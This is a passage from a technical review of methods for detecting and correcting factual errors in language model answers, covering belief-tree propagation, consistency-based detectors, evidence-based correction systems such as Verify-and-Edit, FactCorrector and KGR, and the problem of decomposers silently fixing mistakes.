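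The probability falls to 59%, so BTProp still rates the whole statement as more likely true than false, even though the model rated half of it as almost certainly false. A low score is weak evidence of falsehood, since 12% of true statements also get one.

Corrections count for more in BTProp, which sets their confidence to 1 instead of asking the model to score them. It assumes that a score of 1 has probability 0.8 if the correction is true and 0.2 if it is false. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 gave high confidence scores to a false sentence about the Nigerian historian Adiele Afigbo and to each claim in it, but produced three different dates when it corrected the sub-claim about his death. Under the published settings, if a sub-claim has a score of at least 0.9, three corrections that contradict it lower its estimated probability of being true from 67% to 12%.

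That 12% is too low, because BTProp treats the three corrections as independent when at most one of the dates can be right. Assuming instead that exactly one correction is right whenever the original is wrong would give 34%. BTProp's probabilities are therefore better for ranking statements by how doubtful they are than as literal chances.

### How much do the related beliefs help?

Hou and colleagues measured this ranking with AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen false statement as more doubtful than a randomly chosen true one. Here, guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to test each way of generating children separately on FELM-Science, a set of model-written answers to science questions.

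| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full BTProp | 79.1 |
| Correction only | 77.4 |
| Direct confidence, no tree | 75.5 |
| Premises only | 70.2 |
| Decomposition only | 67.9 |

The full method beats asking the model directly by 3.6 points, and correction alone accounts for about half of that. Correction amounts to asking a question several times and checking whether the answers match the original statement. SelfCheckGPT, a simpler method that samples 20 more answers and looks for disagreement, also scored 77.4. Much of the gain may therefore come from asking repeatedly rather than from reasoning about related facts.

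Premises and decomposition each did worse alone than no tree. One possible reason is that BTProp sorts confidence scores into five ranges, so it treats two statements with scores of 0.91 and 0.99 as equal if neither has children. The direct method can still rank one above the other. Poor premises may also add more noise than information.

The full method beat correction alone by 1.7 points, so the other two types of child may help in combination. But the researchers didn't test the full method with one type removed, and they give no margins of error. They used only one model and one dataset, in which most statements are true, so the gap could be chance.

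Results on other data were mixed. On a second collection covering science and other topics, BTProp scored 79.4 and direct confidence scored 76.0, but on biographies SelfCheckGPT beat BTProp, 82.6 to 80.7. Maieutic prompting did worse than direct confidence on both sets where Hou and colleagues tried it. They used its creators' prompts, which were written for a different task and may have put it at a disadvantage.

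Related beliefs can also mislead. One test statement was that Linux has limited adoption compared with Windows and macOS. The model produced premises about how widely people use Linux, and BTProp wrongly lowered the statement's score. Linux is rare on personal computers and common on servers, so the premises and the statement could both be true.

### When the whole set of beliefs is false

The main objection to all these methods is that beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be false. A model that still believes Canada has 31 million people might also believe that it has about three people per square kilometre and fewer people than Poland, both of which fit the outdated figure. In the worked example, a false statement rises from 67% to 83% when all its parts seem right to the model, so the consistency check makes the error look more credible. *Hallucination Detection via Internal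 States and Structured Reasoning Consistency* (2025) describes the same problem in open-ended question answering, where models build logical arguments on a false premise.

This objection has a formal version. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) tried to locate truth in a model's internal activity by looking for a signal that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, on the assumption that few other features would behave this way. But *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. Consistency across negation isn't enough because reversing every verdict would still leave each statement and its negation with opposite ones. The constraints in a belief tree are harder to satisfy, since entailments between different statements rule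 out many such reversals, but a coherent set of false beliefs would still pass.

Hou and colleagues respond by assuming that errors in the confidence scores are "sporadic". If so, the beliefs near a false one in the tree will usually be true, and in a larger tree they will outweigh it. They don't test this assumption directly, and later evidence is mixed.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. On school science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeated sampling therefore misses a larger share of the larger models' errors.

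A detector based on variation among answers scored 82 to 92 on inconsistent errors and 36 to 54 on self-consistent ones. The lower scores are almost true by definition, since Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of variation. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored somewhat higher on these errors, at 53 to 75. But they only repeated the same question. A belief tree uses different questions, and might catch the error if a model's answers always place Norway in the EU but also place it outside the customs union.

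*Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024), a study of reasoning chains, supports the idea that a model's errors differ from one sample to the next. When asked the nationality of an actor in the film *Hostage for a Day*, GPT-4 wrongly answered "American" four times out of five, so a majority vote would have accepted the answer. But its explanations contradicted one another about who the actor was. Adding a check for contradictions between explanations improved error detection over counting matching answers, by an average of about 3 points on a measure similar to AUROC.

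*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a similar case in a longer text, where a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a life to match. Further samples of the biography agree with it because each makes the same error early on. When the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session, the answers varied. The biography was consistent because the model wrote each sentence to fit the previous ones, not because it had a stable belief about the profession. This suggests asking about each sub-claim without showing the model the answer it came from.

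### Tests on newer models

Fan and colleagues turned this into a method. A model splits its answer into sub-claims, writes up to three questions about each, and answers them without seeing the original text. It then estimates how much the new answers contradict the sub-claim and the sub-claims before it. The final score combines this estimate with how many other full-length answers support the sub-claim. The average AUROC over six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, was 86.4 on biographies and 74.0 on broader topics, compared with 84.1 and 72.3 for the best rival methods. The method brought no gain for GPT-4o on biographies, perhaps because that model's separate answers contradicted its claims only about 7% of the time, compared with 32% for a small Mistral model.

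Bouchard and colleagues found that separate questions performed poorly on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. The best version scored between 56 and 65, depending on the model and topic, while checking whether other full-length answers supported a sub-claim scored between 67 and 79. Their test measures something different from Fan and colleagues', however, because the checker compares the separate replies only with one another. If a model wrote "Norway is a member of the EU" and its five separate replies all stated that it is not, the replies would agree and the false sub-claim would pass. Fan and colleagues' method would catch this error because it compares the replies with the sub-claim itself.

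Even a moderate score can help filter claims. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the least certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. A biography is still usable with half its claims removed, but an argument's conclusion may depend on the premises that were cut.

Changing the context of a question can also reveal a model's uncertainty. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an uninformative sentence before each question, such as a remark that artists can release a record in any year, and measured how much the answers changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, this method scored 82.3 on average across 16 models. Repeating the question unchanged scored 79.2, and asking the models to state their confidence scored 49.0, no better than guessing.

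All these methods measure stability, which is only partly related to truth. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) examined several detectors that use no outside knowledge. Their scores clearly separated answers that stayed the same across prompts from answers that changed, but not correct answers from incorrect ones.

In *Illusions of Confidence?*, the closest recent study to a belief tree, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that answer a question correctly also know the related facts. They took questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer. Under simulated peer pressure, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points where it knew the related facts best and by 28.8 points where it knew them least. Consistent beliefs about related facts therefore seem to indicate firmer knowledge. But every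 original answer in the test was correct, and measuring how well a model knows the related facts requires the correct answers to questions about them. It remains unclear whether a model's beliefs about related facts are less consistent when its original answer is false, as BTProp requires.

None of these newer studies tests BTProp, so the evidence for its advantage over direct questioning still comes from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. BTProp also needs more computation with each extra level, because each one multiplies the number of statements to generate and score.

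A second model can help detect errors that the first one always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Llama's larger size may explain some of that difference. The researchers also trained a small classifier to detect errors from the internal activity of the model that wrote the answer. Adding a second model's activity as it read the same answer raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 1.5 to 8 points when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

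## How are sub-claims corrected against an outside source before the entailment check?

If a model always lists Norway as an EU member, asking it more questions may never expose the mistake, but checking a list of member states would. A support check compares a sub-claim with outside evidence and labels whether the evidence supports it. Correction also rewrites the sub-claim to match the evidence, so that the entailment check uses more accurate premises.

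Only premises that the model generates should be corrected before the entailment check. A sub-claim extracted from the answer must keep the answer's mistakes until the verifier has judged it. The corrected fact should then go in a revised answer.

### The general algorithm

Suppose a checker has turned an answer into a hypothesis, and a model has generated premises to support it. A full correction procedure has six steps:

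1. Choose which premises to check, either all of them or only the doubtful ones.
2. Turn each chosen premise into a query.
3. Retrieve passages or database entries that may answer the query.
4. Compare the premise with what the search returned.
5. Keep the premise if the evidence supports it, and rewrite it if the evidence contradicts it. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, search again with a different query, and drop the premise if that fails too.
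6. Run the entailment check on the corrected premises. Accept the answer if they entail it, reject it if they contradict it, and otherwise leave it undecided.

Rewriting a premise can lead to a different verdict than dropping it. If the checker drops "Canada has 31 million inhabitants" from the earlier example, only Poland's population remains, which isn't enough to determine which country has more people. If it replaces the figure with the current one, the premises support the answer.

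In *Atomic Fact Decomposition Helps Attributed Question Answering*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe ARE, a system that closely follows steps 2 to 5 but works on extracted sub-claims. In their example, an answer states that Tom Brady has won six Super Bowls. ARE isolates this as a sub-claim, finds a page that gives the number as seven, and edits the sub-claim. The first search for another sub-claim, that Brady is an American football quarterback, returns nothing relevant, so ARE expands his name to "Thomas Edward Patrick Brady Jr." and searches again. It rechecks each sub-claim after an edit or a new search, up to a fixed number of attempts, and then puts the edited sub-claims back into the answer.

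Yan and colleagues measured how strongly the retrieved evidence entailed the final answers to 150 questions that people had typed into Google. The full system scored 0.690 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.648 without editing and 0.609 without the second search, so the second search helped more than editing on these questions. The score measures only agreement with the retrieved evidence, so an edit that copied an error from a web page would also raise it.

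### Verify-and-Edit: correcting the reasoning and answering again

*Verify-and-Edit*, an early method of this kind, corrects the facts in a chain of thought and then has the model answer the question again. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the structure of the reasoning because they noticed that GPT-3's logic was usually sound even when its facts were false.

Verify-and-Edit first has GPT-3 answer a question five times, with reasoning. If a majority of the answers agree, it keeps that answer. Otherwise, it edits the reasoning behind the most strongly supported answer one sentence at a time, which happened for about 40% of questions. The exact rule for agreement uses the model's probabilities, but it works much like a vote.

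GPT-3 writes a question to verify each sentence. In one of the paper's examples, the original question asks for the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961, and the reasoning contains the false claim that this president is John Kennedy. A good verifying question is "Who is the US president born on 4 August 1961?", which leads to Barack Obama. A search for the false sentence, or for Kennedy's birthday, would mostly return pages about Kennedy.

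The method then searches for evidence and, for most sources, keeps the three sentences most similar to the question. GPT-3 answers the verifying question from the evidence, and this answer replaces the original sentence. Once every sentence has gone through this, GPT-3 uses the edited reasoning to answer the original question again.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Questions in 2WikiMultihop and HotpotQA require several facts, while the task in FEVER is to judge claims.

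| Source of evidence | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihop | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority vote only | 31.2 | 27.7 | 52.0 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 33.1 | 53.6 |
| Google | 37.7 | 33.6 | 53.9 |
| Paragraphs supplied with the questions | 56.8 | 37.2 | – |

Because GPT-3 is long obsolete, the differences between the rows are more useful than the accuracy figures. The supplied paragraphs include the ones needed to answer each question, along with some distractors, so the last row approximates a very good search. On HotpotQA, these paragraphs raised accuracy by 25.6 points, while Google search raised it by 6.5, which suggests that finding the right evidence was the main obstacle. On 2WikiMultihop, the paragraphs added only 9.5 points, so something else must have limited the method there.

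Zhao and colleagues also had two volunteers compare edited and unedited reasoning for 50 questions. They judged the edited version more factual in 53% of cases and the unedited version in 17%, with the rest tied. But the volunteers often disagreed with each other, so this is fairly weak evidence.

### Which premises are worth checking?

Verify-and-Edit saves searches by checking an answer only when the model's sampled answers to the same question disagree. When Zhao and colleagues raised the threshold so that the method also edited answers with majority agreement, accuracy fell. Most of the extra answers were already right, and editing them added noise.

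Verify-and-Edit never checks an error that the model repeats consistently. Xu and colleagues replaced the vote with their own score, which also counts contradictions between the explanations. With GPT-4 and the supplied paragraphs, Verify-and-Edit's accuracy then rose by a further 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.8 on 2WikiMultihop. In the HotpotQA data, the new score flagged 68 wrong answers that the vote had missed, but also 53 right answers that the vote had passed.

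Neither rule catches an error that a model repeats every time for the same wrong reason, and Tan and colleagues found that such errors make up a larger share of errors in larger models. It therefore seems better to check every premise when an argument has only two or three. Selecting which sub-claims to check saves more work on a long answer with dozens of them.

### FactCorrector: weighing all the evidence together

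A more recent method, FactCorrector, compares every sub-claim in a long answer with all the evidence found for the whole answer, then revises the answer. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) built it on an existing fact-checking system, FactReasoner, and describe it in *FACTCORRECTOR*. They call sub-claims "atoms" and retrieved passages "contexts".

FactCorrector splits the answer into sub-claims, called atoms, replaces pronouns with names, and runs a Google search for each atom to find relevant contexts. A model then labels the relation between each context and each atom as entailment, contradiction or neutral, and gives the label a probability. The model also compares contexts with one another. FactCorrector ignores the neutral pairs and combines the rest in a probabilistic graph. Each atom starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each context from a reliable source starts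 with a 99% chance.

A simplified example shows how conflicting evidence is combined. Suppose one page contradicts "Norway is a member of the EU" with probability 0.95, and another, about Norway's place in the European single market, seems to support it with probability 0.6. If both pages count as certainly true and nothing else bears on the atom, the chance that the atom is true is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 7%

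FactCorrector labels an atom true if its probability is above 50%, false if it is below, and unverified if it is exactly 50%, as when there is no relevant evidence. It then gives a language model the original answer, the false and unverified atoms, and the contexts linked to the false ones. The model rewrites the answer, correcting the false atoms where it can and leaving out the unverified ones. FactCorrector scores the new version and keeps it only if a larger share of its atoms is supported than before. It repeats the process until that share reaches a set target or stops rising.

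RAC, an earlier method, corrects each atom using only the evidence retrieved for that atom. FactCorrector can also use evidence retrieved for a different atom, such as a page about the Council's voting rules that also lists the member states.

The main test used 200 items from VELI5, a dataset that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues built from questions on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Reddit users wrote about half the answers in the full dataset, and a model wrote the other half with deliberate mistakes. The table shows the average share of supported atoms before and after correction. In each row, the same model corrected and scored the answers.

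| Model | Before | After, from the model's own knowledge | After RAC | After FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

For three of the four models, correction without outside evidence did about as well as FactCorrector. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen similar Reddit threads in training. Evidence made more difference on 183 biographies by ChatGPT. Granite and gpt-oss made the biographies less accurate when they relied on their own knowledge, with changes of −0.03 and −0.28 (the change in score divided by the average of the scores before and after). With FactCorrector, the changes were +0.26 and +0.40. An outside source therefore seems most useful for obscure details, where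 a model is also most likely to write a false premise.

On 200 answers about history, whose atoms were already about 89% supported or better, FactCorrector changed little, with gains between 0 and 0.04.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because FactReasoner identifies the errors, decides whether to keep a revision and grades the final result. In a small user study of 30 answers, which is a more independent test, people judged that FactCorrector had corrected 67.4% of the false atoms but preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. The researchers also tested it on 100 true claims that needed no correction, each paired with both supporting and conflicting evidence. A separate model judged that the meaning had stayed the same in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on which model made the corrections.

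### ZeroFEC: using entailment to choose a correction

Entailment can also help choose between possible corrections. Huang, Chan and Ji (2023), in *Zero-shot Faithful Factual Error Correction*, present ZeroFEC, which receives a claim together with a passage of evidence. It picks out each piece of the claim that could be wrong, such as a noun, a verb or a "not", and writes a question to which that piece is the answer. It then answers the question from the evidence and turns the result into a new statement. Each statement is a candidate correction, with the score

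score = entailment(evidence → candidate) + word overlap(candidate, original claim)

The first term favours candidates that the evidence supports, and the second favours small changes. The original claim is also a candidate, so ZeroFEC can leave a correct claim unchanged.

Huang and colleagues call a correction "faithful" if the evidence supports it, which is different from being faithful to an answer. They warn that a correction can be true and still fail this test. For example, if the evidence only describes how contagious COVID-19 is, a correction stating that most infected people recover is true but unsupported, and it changes the subject.

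On FEVER, ZeroFEC scored 39.2 on a measure that compares its edits with reference corrections, while a model trained on 58,000 examples scored 35.5. However, its choice of correction depends heavily on the entailment model. In one biomedical example, the correct candidate stated that the protein clathrin stabilises the cell's spindle apparatus during mitosis. The entailment model ranked another candidate higher, one that named anaphase, only one stage of mitosis. Further training on biomedical questions fixed this case.

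### KGR: correcting a draft from a knowledge graph

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting*, present KGR, which checks a model's draft answer against Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph made up of triples such as (Ottawa, capital of, Canada). A language model carries out most of the work:

1. It extracts the factual claims from the draft, including those in the reasoning.
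2. It picks out the important people, places and things in the claims, and the system retrieves the triples around them.
3. It reads the triples in batches and selects the relevant ones.
4. It compares each claim with the selected triples and suggests a correction.
5. It rewrites the draft to follow the suggestions.

Sometimes the steps have to run more than once, because correcting one claim can make another claim that depends on it false. In one example, the question asks which region's capital is the city where Alex Shevelev died. ChatGPT's draft gives the city as Moscow, the capital of Russia's Central Federal District. Wikidata lists his place of death as Rome, so KGR changes the city in the first round. The draft then wrongly treats Rome as the capital of the Central Federal District, and the second round corrects the region to Lazio.

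The table compares KGR with other methods on about 50 questions from each of three datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, first for ChatGPT and then for text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3 used in Verify-and-Edit.

| Method | Simple Question | Mintaka | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, no evidence | 10 / 38 | 53 / 46 | 25 / 29 |
| CRITIC, which revises from web text | 12 / 38 | 51 / 44 | 31 / 27 |
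| Graph facts about the question | 54 / 56 | 48 / 44 | 28 / 22 |
| KGR | 58 / 54 | 53 / 52 | 33 / 34 |

Each question counts for about two percentage points, so most of these differences amount to only a few questions. Using a knowledge graph clearly helped only on Simple Question, where each question needs a single fact and comes from a knowledge graph. There, looking up the things named in the question before the model answered worked about as well as correcting the draft.

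KGR plausibly has an advantage on multi-step questions, because the necessary fact may concern something the question doesn't name. When asked for the birthday of Frédéric Chopin's father, ChatGPT correctly named the father as Nicolas Chopin but got the date wrong. A search based on the question alone could miss the triple with his date of birth, because only the draft contains his name. KGR scored higher than the question-based search on Mintaka and HotpotQA for both models, but the samples are too small to show how large the advantage is.

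Guan and colleagues traced most of KGR's failures to the steps that choose entities and triples. On Mintaka, the language model found 60% of the relevant entities, and only 45% of those it chose were right. It also picked out common words such as "films", which brought in many useless triples. To correct a claim about Norway, KGR has to find the right entry and then choose the triple about membership from all those recorded there.

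### Logical forms for false premises in questions

The question itself can contain a false premise. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, give the example "Is penicillin safe for treating my shellfish allergy symptoms?" Penicillin doesn't treat allergies, but a model might reply only that the drug is generally safe.

Their method turns a question into a *logical form*, which names a relation and the things it connects. For example, a question about whether the third *Lord of the Rings* film was up for the best-director Oscar becomes, in shortened form,

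Nominated(The Return of the King, Best Director)

The method searches a knowledge graph for the closest match, and a language model decides whether the question conflicts with that match. If so, the method adds a warning to the question that it contains a false premise. The model then answers with this warning, but the method doesn't supply the correct fact.

Qin and colleagues tested the detection step with GPT-4o mini on questions that other researchers had built from a subset of Wikidata. Without a graph, the model detected 44% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound questions. With the best graph search and the original wording of the questions, it detected 89%, with 13% false alarms. Using the logical form for both the search and the judgement raised detection to 94% and cut false alarms to 1%. On FEVER, where the evidence is text, logical forms cut false alarms from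 39% to 16% but lowered detection from 96% to 94%.

The effect on the final answers was smaller. Accuracy rose by 1 to 9 percentage points across six models, but these gains are weak evidence of how well a model can use such a warning. The questions were all yes-or-no, and the correct answer to one with a false premise was always "no", so the warning nearly revealed the answer. For GPT-4o mini, which gained the most, a general warning that any question might contain a false premise worked just as well.

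A correction method could run a similar check on the assumptions in its own questions. The earlier question "When did Norway join the EU?" assumes MemberOf(Norway, EU), which a checker could look up before a model answers with a year.

### The two examples in a knowledge graph

Wikidata contains about 1.5 billion statements. A core statement can carry *qualifiers*, which add details such as the year a person received an award (Adam and Kliegr, 2024, *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs*). For the two running examples, the important qualifiers are dates. The records below illustrate the format and are not copied from Wikidata.

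| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | member of | European Union | start: 1 May 2004 |
| United Kingdom | member of | European Union | start: 1 January 1973; end: 31 January 2020 |
| Canada | population | 41,798,407 | date: 1 July 2026 |
| Canada | population | 31 million | date: 2001 |
| Poland | population | 37,333,000 | date: 2025 |

A membership holds on a given date if it started on or before that date and had not ended by then. If a program reduced the United Kingdom's record to a triple with no dates, it would accept the false premise that the country is still a member, and therefore the argument that it has a vote in the Council.

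In one example, the premises to check are that Norway is a member of the EU and that every member state has a vote in the Council. A correct graph has no membership record for Norway, but a missing record doesn't prove the first premise false, since someone may have failed to enter it. The checker can conclude that the premise is false only if it can confirm that the list of members is complete. The EU has 27 members, so if the graph contains 27 current memberships and none is Norway's, the checker can safely rewrite the premise as "Norway is not a member of the EU".

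The corrected premises no longer entail that Norway has a vote, so the checker stops accepting that false answer. But they don't entail that Norway lacks a vote either, because "Every member state has a vote" doesn't rule out votes for non-members. A strict NLI model should label the pair neutral, which leaves the answer undecided. To reject it, the checker needs the further premise that only member states have a vote. After a premise is corrected, the model may therefore have to generate a new one, which also needs checking.

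In the Canada example, the false premise is "Canada has 31 million inhabitants". The graph contains that figure with the date 2001, so a checker that ignored dates could find a perfect match and keep the premise. A checker that compares dates would use the latest figure and write "Canada had 41.8 million inhabitants on 1 July 2026". For Poland it would write "Poland had 37.3 million inhabitants in 2025". The gap between the two populations is far too large for the difference in dates to matter. The premises now support the answer, so the checker correctly accepts it instead of wrongly rejecting it.

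The latest figure in the graph may still be too old. If the most recent Canadian record were the 2021 census count of 36,991,981 people, the corrected premise would still put Canada below Poland's 37.3 million, and the checker would again reject the right answer. Keeping the date in the rewritten premise at least allows a verifier to detect that the figures come from different years.

The table below shows how correction changes each verdict. It includes the earlier variant in which the model overstated Canada's population but reached the right conclusion.

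| False premise | Corrected premise | Verdict before, inference only | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway is a member of the EU | Norway is not a member of the EU | Accept a wrong answer | Undecided; reject if only members can vote |
| Canada has 31 million inhabitants | Canada had 41.8 million on 1 July 2026 | Reject a right answer | Accept |
| Canada has 60 million inhabitants | Canada had 41.8 million on 1 July 2026 | Accept a right answer for a bad reason | Accept for a good reason |

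### Text or graph?

Text generally covers more subjects than a graph. In *ClaimVer*, Dammu, Naidu and colleagues (2024) matched 1,677 test claims with facts retrieved from Wikidata. The facts supported 316 claims, contradicted 293 and couldn't settle the other 1,068, or 64%. The test used only texts that mentioned at least two Wikidata entries, so the unsettled share might be even higher for other texts. But not all the unsettled claims reflect gaps in the graph, because the search followed at most three links between any two entries and may have missed relevant facts.

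Finding a relevant text doesn't guarantee a verdict. Adam and Kliegr had Llama 3 70B check 1,719 true biomedical statements and the same number of false ones against research abstracts. It confirmed only 44% of the true statements, and 88% of all the statements it confirmed were true. The 44% is low partly because the check accepted only direct proof and counted mere indications as a failure to confirm.

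A program can read a start date or a census year directly from a knowledge graph, while in running text the date of a population figure may be several paragraphs away or missing. But graph records can be incomplete too. Adam and Kliegr cite an estimate that more than a million Wikidata statements lack a qualifier that the site's rules require. If a membership record lacks its end date, a checker could replace a true premise with a false one.

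Graphs also give more stable results than web searches. Guan and colleagues ran several rounds of correction on the same HotpotQA questions. The results of KGR, which uses a graph, stayed about the same after the first round, but those of CRITIC, which uses web searches, tended to get worse. The searches returned different evidence each time, so a later round could undo an earlier correction.

The amount of work depends on whether a suitable graph already exists. Looking up a population in Wikidata is easy, but an organisation that wants to check answers against its own documents has to build a graph from them first. *Position* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a review of how graphs can help language models, cites a system that needed 281 minutes to process a million tokens of text with GPT-4. Many such systems have to rebuild the whole graph after even a small change to the documents, although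 newer methods can update it in parts. Searching a dense graph for connected facts can also take more than ten minutes.

With text, most of the work is reading and comparing. FactCorrector compares every atom with every retrieved context. If an answer has 10 atoms and the search for each atom returns five different pages, it needs 500 comparisons. An answer with 20 atoms needs 2,000, because doubling the number of atoms also doubles the number of pages. To reduce this work, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained a small model to write a correction in a single step. It also improved the VELI5 answers, but less than the full method did.

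A checker could use both kinds of source, looking up memberships, dates and populations in a graph and searching text for everything else, including rules such as who may vote in the Council. Triples are poorly suited to such a rule because it contains words like "every" and "only".

### Which methods correct premises before an entailment check?

None of the methods above carries out the whole algorithm. Most either stop after revising an answer or check only whether the evidence supports the revision.

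| Method | What it corrects | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Verify-and-Edit | The reasoning behind an uncertain answer | The model answers again |
| Logical forms | Nothing; it flags a false premise in the question | The model answers with a warning |
| ARE | Sub-claims extracted from a finished answer | The system rechecks them against evidence and puts them back |
| FactCorrector | A finished answer | The system scores the new version against evidence |
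| KGR | A draft answer and its reasoning | The system may repeat the process |
| ZeroFEC | A single claim | Nothing further |

ARE, FactCorrector and ZeroFEC use entailment only to test whether evidence supports a statement, not whether a set of corrected premises entails an answer. KGR can correct reasoning as well as conclusions, but it doesn't separately test whether the conclusion follows.

Verify-and-Edit comes closest, because it corrects the premises before the model gives its final answer. However, its last step produces a new answer, which may be better than the original, whereas a checker needs a verdict on the original. One could get that verdict by replacing the last step with an entailment check that uses the edited reasoning as the premise and the original answer as the hypothesis. The Norway example suggests that this check should distinguish a contradicted answer from an unsupported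 one, and let the model supply a missing premise before it gives a verdict.

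## When does correction hide an error or create a new one?

If an answer gives Poland's population as 47 million, a decomposer that has learned the right figure might instead write "Poland has 37 million inhabitants", a *silent correction*. The verifier will find good evidence for this sub-claim and pass it, so the answer gets credit for a figure it didn't contain.

### Why extracted sub-claims must keep their mistakes

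If the rest of the answer yields nine true sub-claims, a faithful decomposition gives an average score of 0.9 and the answer fails under the strict rule. If the decomposer silently corrects the error, the answer scores 1 and passes. Inaccurate answers gain most from this because they contain more mistakes to correct. A decomposer can only correct mistakes it detects, so models with more factual knowledge might make silent corrections more often unless instructed not to.

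The checker can correct generated premises immediately, because doing so doesn't hide any error in the answer. But some answers include their own reasons, such as "Canada has more people than Poland because it has 60 million". The 60 million figure is a premise, but it is also part of the answer, so the checker should judge it as written and record the error. It can then use a corrected copy to test whether Canada has more people than Poland.

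*DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) describes the same problem with an actor's date of birth and proposes a way to measure altered claims. The *correctness* of a decomposition is the fraction of its sub-claims that the original text entails. Its *completeness* estimates whether the sub-claims together cover the original. The Poland example should score low on both, since "47 million" does not entail "37 million" and no sub-claim contains the original figure.

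On Huang's test data, Qwen3-32B scored 94.8% for correctness and Mistral NeMo 80.1%. Three much smaller models that Huang trained to split claims scored about 99% or more. Using the measures as a reward in training barely changed correctness, which was already 98.9% without them.

The small NLI model that computes these scores may not detect silent corrections well. It was 99.1% accurate on Huang's test pairs, but the unsupported claims for correctness came from elsewhere in the same Wikipedia summary rather than being copies with one detail changed. On MultiNLI, a general NLI dataset, only 59% of the pairs it accepted were real entailments.

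Silent correction is probably rare in recent decomposers, although no audit has counted it separately. Bouchard and colleagues found one misstatement of any kind in 410 sub-claims. If about a quarter of those sub-claims repeated a mistake, as in the study as a whole, the decomposer had roughly 100 chances to correct one silently and did so at most once. However, many of the mistakes were probably about obscure details, and a decomposer is more likely to correct an error about a well-known fact, such as the population of Poland.

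Models often abandon a mistake without comment when they are solving a problem. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning at the start of 12 open models' reasoning. A model passed if the inserted text had some effect and the model either kept the same position from that text to its final answer or pointed out the flaw that made it change. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because they changed position without explanation. Splitting an answer is a different task, so this rate doesn't apply to it, but the result is a reason to tell a decomposer explicitly not to correct mistakes.

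### HallDetect: copying claims word for word

In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) present HallDetect, which checks whether a source document supports an answer. They prompt its decomposer to copy each claim exactly, "even if it appears implausible, incorrect, or contradictory", and not to use outside knowledge.

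A small NLI model then compares each claim with the whole document and with successively smaller pieces of it, down to sixteenths. The claim's score is

s = highest entailment probability − highest contradiction probability

where the two probabilities can come from different pieces. Suppose the document gives Poland's population as 37 million. With invented probabilities, the copied claim of 47 million might score 0.02 − 0.95 = −0.93, while a silently corrected claim might score 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96.

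The score for the whole answer is

1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

and HallDetect flags the answer if this is at least 0.5. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect sets the result to 1, so a single contradicted claim is enough. The rule is less consistent for claims that the document doesn't mention, which score close to zero. If nine claims score 0.95 and the tenth scores 0.01, the result is 0.40 and the answer passes. If the tenth scores −0.01, HallDetect flags the answer.

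The table shows results for three small models from 2024, used as decomposers. F1 combines the two percentages into a score with a maximum of 1.

| Test set | Flags that were right | Unsupported answers caught | F1 | F1 of the NLI model on whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS, news summaries | 58–64% | 96–100% | 0.73–0.77 | 0.64 |
| FalseSum, altered summaries | 53–62% | 86–95% | 0.68–0.73 | 0.47 |
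| PubMedQA, biomedicine | 31–51% | 89–98% | 0.46–0.67 | 0.43 |
| TofuEval, dialogue summaries | 21–22% | 82–95% | 0.33–0.36 | 0.29 |

HallDetect catches most unsupported answers but raises many false alarms, and about four in five of its flags on dialogue summaries were wrong. These results don't show how much the copying instruction helps, because Oukelmoun and colleagues didn't test HallDetect without it. HallDetect also checks at most ten claims per answer, so it can miss a mistake in a long answer.

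Copying text word for word can also cause errors. Oukelmoun and colleagues say pronouns are their system's main weakness, because a claim that has lost its "he" or "it" can look like a contradiction. Their prompt requires standalone sentences but forbids rephrasing, and a decomposer can't make "It has 47 million inhabitants" standalone without replacing "It".

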